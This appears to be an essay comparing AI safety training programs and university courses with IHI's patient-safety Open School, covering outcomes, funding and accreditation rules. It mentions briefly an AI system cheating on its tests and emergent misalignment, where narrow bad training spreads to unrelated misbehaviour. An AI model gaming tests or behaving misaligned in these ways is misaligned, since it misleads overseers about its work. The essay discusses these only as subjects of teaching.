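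BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. That figure isn't in the table because BlueDot doesn't define such roles, which could include jobs in biosecurity. If all 10,000 people had graduated, 25% would be 2,500 people. That would be a large share of the field, since BlueDot says on the same web page that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. More likely, far fewer than 10,000 graduated, or BlueDot counts a wider range of jobs.

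The career figures for MATS are also hard to interpret. MATS now gives 75%, compared with about 80% in an earlier announcement. Either share is high, but MATS selects its fellows through interviews, work tests and coding assessments, so many of them would probably have found work in AI safety without it.

A fairer test would compare applicants who were barely accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. SPAR is well placed to run one because it expects to accept only about one in twelve applications, so many applicants will narrowly miss out. For now, Kairos has searched its records and found about 80 people who took part in at least one of its programs and later got full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Kairos believes its programs deserve credit for a large fraction of these careers, but acknowledges that it can't be sure what they would have done otherwise.

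IHI doesn't seem to track its learners' careers. This matters less for the Open School than for the fellowships, because a nurse who takes the courses and carries on nursing has done what IHI wanted.

### Basics for a profession, or recruits for a specialty

A nursing student with a free account could start an Open School lesson at any time without asking permission. To take a BlueDot course, she would have to apply by a deadline, be admitted and keep pace with a group.

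Self-paced lessons need no teachers, while a class of 150 split into discussion groups of eight would need 19 groups, each with a leader. But discussion may be worth the extra staff in AI safety, where less is settled. IHI can write a multiple-choice question about whether the share of patients phoned on time is a process measure, but nobody can yet write a fair one about whether a method for controlling today's models will work on much more capable ones. Even in quality improvement, the nursing students in Maxwell's study who added a seminar to their IHI modules did better than those who took the modules alone.

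Selecting applicants produces more motivated groups, but it leaves out the people who most need a basic course. Hospitals need everyone to report near misses, and software companies have a similar need. An engineer who has never heard of an AI system cheating on its tests may not think to check for it, and is unlikely to apply for a fellowship.

The AI safety programs are mostly not trying to reach that engineer. Kairos judges its work largely by how many people move into full-time roles. It used to expect the most promising participants to need one to three years before they made a difference, and now estimates five to nine months. The budgets reflect the same priority. The stipends for MATS's summer 2026 fellows come to

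120 × $15,000 = $1.8 million,

which would pay for 72,000 students to take IHI's certificate courses at the university price. This doesn't make MATS poor value, since a single fellow might find a flaw in a model that millions of people use. It does mean that a program like MATS can't give a whole profession a shared minimum of knowledge.

The two fields also differ in how long a syllabus stays current. IHI still teaches the Model for Improvement, which dates from 1993. BlueDot began rebuilding all its courses in 2025, after concluding from OpenAI's o3 model that AI progress had sped up, and interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach. The student groups at Harvard and MIT label each curriculum with its semester. Programs outside the university can rewrite a course in months, but a fixed syllabus that needs university approval may be out of date before the first class.

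Both movements have student groups, but the AI safety groups get much more outside help. In 2025 Kairos took over funding student organizers from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Kairos pays organizers and pairs them with mentors. It supported 15 organizers a semester at first and now supports more than 100. It also looks for students to start groups where none exist. Kairos' *Help us launch AI safety university groups* describes searching LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites for possible founders, interviewing them, and helping them find co-founders and build a website.

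This support could help some groups survive their leaders' graduation, which some Open School chapters did not. But it also makes the number of groups a poor measure of student demand, because Kairos may have recruited a group's founder. The money could also stop, since Kairos's $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving covers two years. The Open School's free accounts also depended partly on foundations.

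### AI safety in degree courses by 2026

Nobody seems to have counted how many universities teach AI safety. The nearest thing to a course list is in *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), which reviewed an illustrative sample of syllabuses. The sample includes an undergraduate introduction to AI safety at Stanford, a seminar at Princeton, a course on trustworthy AI at Carnegie Mellon and a student-led introduction at the University of California, Berkeley. *Beyond Prompting* found that courses in Japan mostly emphasized ethics and general literacy, with less practice in testing AI systems for failures.

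Other courses have appeared since or were missing from the sample. Princeton also taught a graduate course on AI safety and alignment in spring 2025, which Zhang recommends for its debates about research papers. University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* describes a six-credit master's course for summer 2026 with weekly lectures and exercises. The course has three instructors, so it should depend less on one enthusiast.

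This shows that a student at a leading research university may be able to study AI safety for credit, but not that many students have to. The best data on requirements cover AI ethics, a related but different subject. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 US institutions that together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. They could analyze 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors.

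| Requirement | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI course | 92% | 78.2% |
| A course on AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

The 37.9% is 25 majors, at most about 4% of the institutions searched, and most computing students at those institutions take other degrees. An ethics course could also cover only privacy and biased hiring software, and not the loss of control that worries many AI safety researchers. But a computer science degree with no separate ethics course might still cover safety in another class.

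Machine learning courses are the obvious place for such a unit, and 77% of the AI majors require a machine learning course. How much time these courses give to safety is unknown. CS2023, the curriculum guidelines from three professional societies, suggests how to build a course of this kind. Its AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by Eaton, Dodds and colleagues (2023), gives four of the course's 44 hours to applications and societal impact. It recommends spreading those hours through the term instead of holding a separate ethics session.

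### Who started the courses?

Boaz Barak, a computer science professor, started Harvard's first AI safety course in fall 2025. He asked for ideas in an online post, *Call for suggestions*, and one person who replied already taught an AI safety course elsewhere. The head teaching assistant describes the course in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. It drew 274 interest forms, and about 69 students took it. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak explained that he would cap enrollment to keep discussion effective and because computing power was limited.

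To get in, students had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly, such as writing insecure code, also makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Later they reproduced another published result and added a small variation of their own. For the final project, they either did more work of this kind or tried original research, then wrote a paper and presented a poster.

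In the university's own evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). But these students had done a demanding assignment to get a place. The head teaching assistant doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it depended on students wanting to learn and gave little weight to grades. A compulsory version would need clearer instructions and more staff time.

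AISST was already running its introductory fellowship that fall, and its description of past fellows suggests it had been doing so for some time. The student group therefore seems to predate the course. But the teaching assistant's account doesn't mention the group, and nothing on record shows that the group asked for the course or that Barak started it in response.

Teachers also led in Japan, where Phan and colleagues created a seven-week graduate elective at a private science and engineering university. In 2024, 35 students took it. The course required no programming. Students worked in groups of five or six on cases such as a model that confidently states false information, and planned how to test for the problem and reduce it. Of the 19 who answered a survey at the end, 16 felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. Like most of the Open School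 studies, this survey measured students' opinions of their own learning.

Phan and colleagues justify the course by pointing to a gap in Japanese teaching. The programs they reviewed include BlueDot's courses, so an extracurricular program may have been one of their models. But their review also cites a course from 2025, so they wrote at least part of it after their own students had enrolled. They don't mention a student group at their university.

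Berkeley is the clearest case of students getting AI safety into a university's course offerings. Its introduction to AI safety is a DeCal, one of the student-taught courses that Berkeley students can take for credit. Phan and colleagues describe a course with readings, written reflections and two or three small projects, including programming. This resembles what the Open School chapter did at British Columbia, except that the Berkeley students teach the course themselves. It is unclear whether an existing club started the course.

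BlueDot began in 2021 as a student initiative running reading groups at Cambridge, and by the next year it was a separate organization teaching 400 people. Its founders could reach far more people this way than by persuading one university to add an elective, and they did not have to wait for a curriculum committee.

### Do the fellowships push universities or relieve them?

Outside programs have made it easier to start a university course. One example is AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from a French nonprofit. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists courses that use its materials, including ones at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and the University of British Columbia. The list also includes reading groups and training camps, so being listed doesn't mean that students got credit. But a lecturer who can use an existing textbook has much less to prepare, as does a nursing lecturer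 who can use IHI's lessons.

At least one major funder of fellowships is also trying to get the subject into degrees. Coefficient Giving is paying for Kairos's expansion. Someone from the organization, commenting on the teaching assistant's account of the Harvard course, also said it might help with administrative costs if faculty or graduate students wanted to run a version of the course.

The argument that fellowships relieve universities of pressure to teach AI safety is mostly speculative. Harvard's course had places for only about a quarter of those who expressed interest. Some of the others could apply to AISST, which gives the department less reason to open a second class. Vineet Arora described this kind of relief at Chicago, but nobody seems to have reported it at Harvard.

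Recruitment could also weaken the pressure on universities. Kairos reports that more people are making risky moves into AI safety, including dropping out of university. A student who leaves can't campaign for a course next year, or stay on for a doctorate and eventually teach one. Medical students who earned IHI's certificate usually stayed in their degree, so they could keep pressing their school for change.

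Teachers are scarce as well. Many of the people who know the subject best work at AI companies and nonprofits, and they give their time to programs like MATS, which had 100 mentors in summer 2026. Barak works part-time at OpenAI. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he wrote that he was trying to find a range of speakers but that OpenAI's were easier to get. One reader of the teaching assistant's account worried that such a course might play down the dangers of what AI companies are building. Another was more concerned that the people most committed to AI safety don't get to teach it because universities rarely hire them.

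Universities can't easily outsource their AI safety teaching to fellowships. IHI's courses had no limit on places, so a school could require them of a whole class. A computer science department can't send 400 students to MATS, and even BlueDot would need dozens of extra groups to take them. If fellowships do hold back university teaching, it is probably by attracting the students who would otherwise have asked for a course. That effect is harder to detect than outsourcing, which can be traced through course certificates.

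There is too little evidence to settle the question. A researcher could compare universities where Kairos recently started a group with similar ones where it looked for a founder but didn't find one, then count the AI safety courses at both a few years later. Kairos should already have a record of where it has looked. The comparison would be imperfect because universities with a willing founder may also have more interested faculty.

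### What computing's accreditor requires

In medicine, an accreditor can push a reluctant program to act. US doctors generally can't get a license without residency training in an accredited program, so when the ACGME told programs to offer work on quality improvement, they had to respond. The LCME could put the same pressure on medical schools to teach patient safety, but so far it hasn't.

ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States and elsewhere, has much less power. Its accreditation is voluntary and programmers don't need a license, so a university that dislikes an ABET rule can give up its accreditation and its graduates can still write software.

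ABET's rules also ask for very little on AI safety so far, as do the CS2023 guidelines.

| Document | Applies to | Closest requirement to AI safety | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABET's general criteria | All accredited computing degrees | Ethics, security, privacy and the effects of computing on society | In force |
| Proposed change to those criteria | All accredited computing degrees | "Responsible use" of AI | Final action due in fall 2027 |
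| New ABET criteria for AI degrees | Accredited degrees with AI or machine learning in the title | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" | Final vote due 6 November 2026 |
| CS2023 | No one, since it is guidance | Three hours on AI applications and societal impact | Published |

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which covers the 2026–27 cycle, doesn't require bachelor's programs in computing to teach anything specifically about AI. Graduates must be able to make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles, and a department could teach this entirely through cases about data breaches. The criteria set topics, but each department decides which courses cover them.

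The new rules for AI degrees go further. *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), from CSAB, which represents computing within ABET, lists seven fundamental topics that these degrees must cover, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI." The topics share at least 42 credit hours with more advanced material, but none has its own minimum, so one lecture on privacy and another on bias might satisfy the responsible AI requirement. ABET's computing commission approved the rules in July. CSAB (2026) expected them to pass the final vote and take effect in fall 2027, but there seems to be no public report of the result yet.

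The proposal for all computing degrees would add "responsible use of artificial intelligence" to a line about the techniques and tools that students need for computing practice. A department could probably comply by teaching students to check code that an AI assistant wrote, which is useful but has little to do with whether developers can keep a powerful model under control. CSAB says the proposal will be open for comment for a year before anyone makes a final decision.

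CS2023 is more specific about content but is not binding. Its *Executive Summary* (ACM, IEEE Computer Society and AAAI, 2024) defines the "CS Core" as the topics every graduate must know. Of the 270 core hours, 12 are for AI, and three of those cover applications and societal impact, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and human oversight. None of the 12 units in the AI chapter is about safety or alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

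An earlier draft of the guidelines allotted two hours instead of three. ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023) records a comment that the draft needed more emphasis on ethics. The drafters agreed and added an hour, but split it between ethics and generative models, the systems that produce text and images. BlueDot's entry course is more than eight times as long as the full three hours. Muzny and colleagues found no record of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum.

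Rules can also lag behind the subject. The professional societies revise the computing guidelines only about once every ten years. Large language models came into wide use after the first draft of the 2023 version, so the drafters had to add them. Eaton and colleagues wrote that their chapter was as current as they could make it in 2023, and told teachers to keep up with new developments. Broad wording has some advantages, because a rule that named specific safety methods could be obsolete before most departments complied.

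If a residency program offers no quality improvement teaching of its own and points to IHI's certificates, the ACGME's rule makes that choice visible. Computer science has a weak accreditor, so a department that teaches no AI safety may never have considered it, whether or not the university has a student group on the subject. Extracurricular courses could therefore remain the only AI safety teaching at many universities for years without having replaced any teaching by the department.

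If ABET's rules for AI degrees take effect, departments will need to show that they cover "responsible AI". A busy lecturer could assign BlueDot's free 90-minute introduction as homework.
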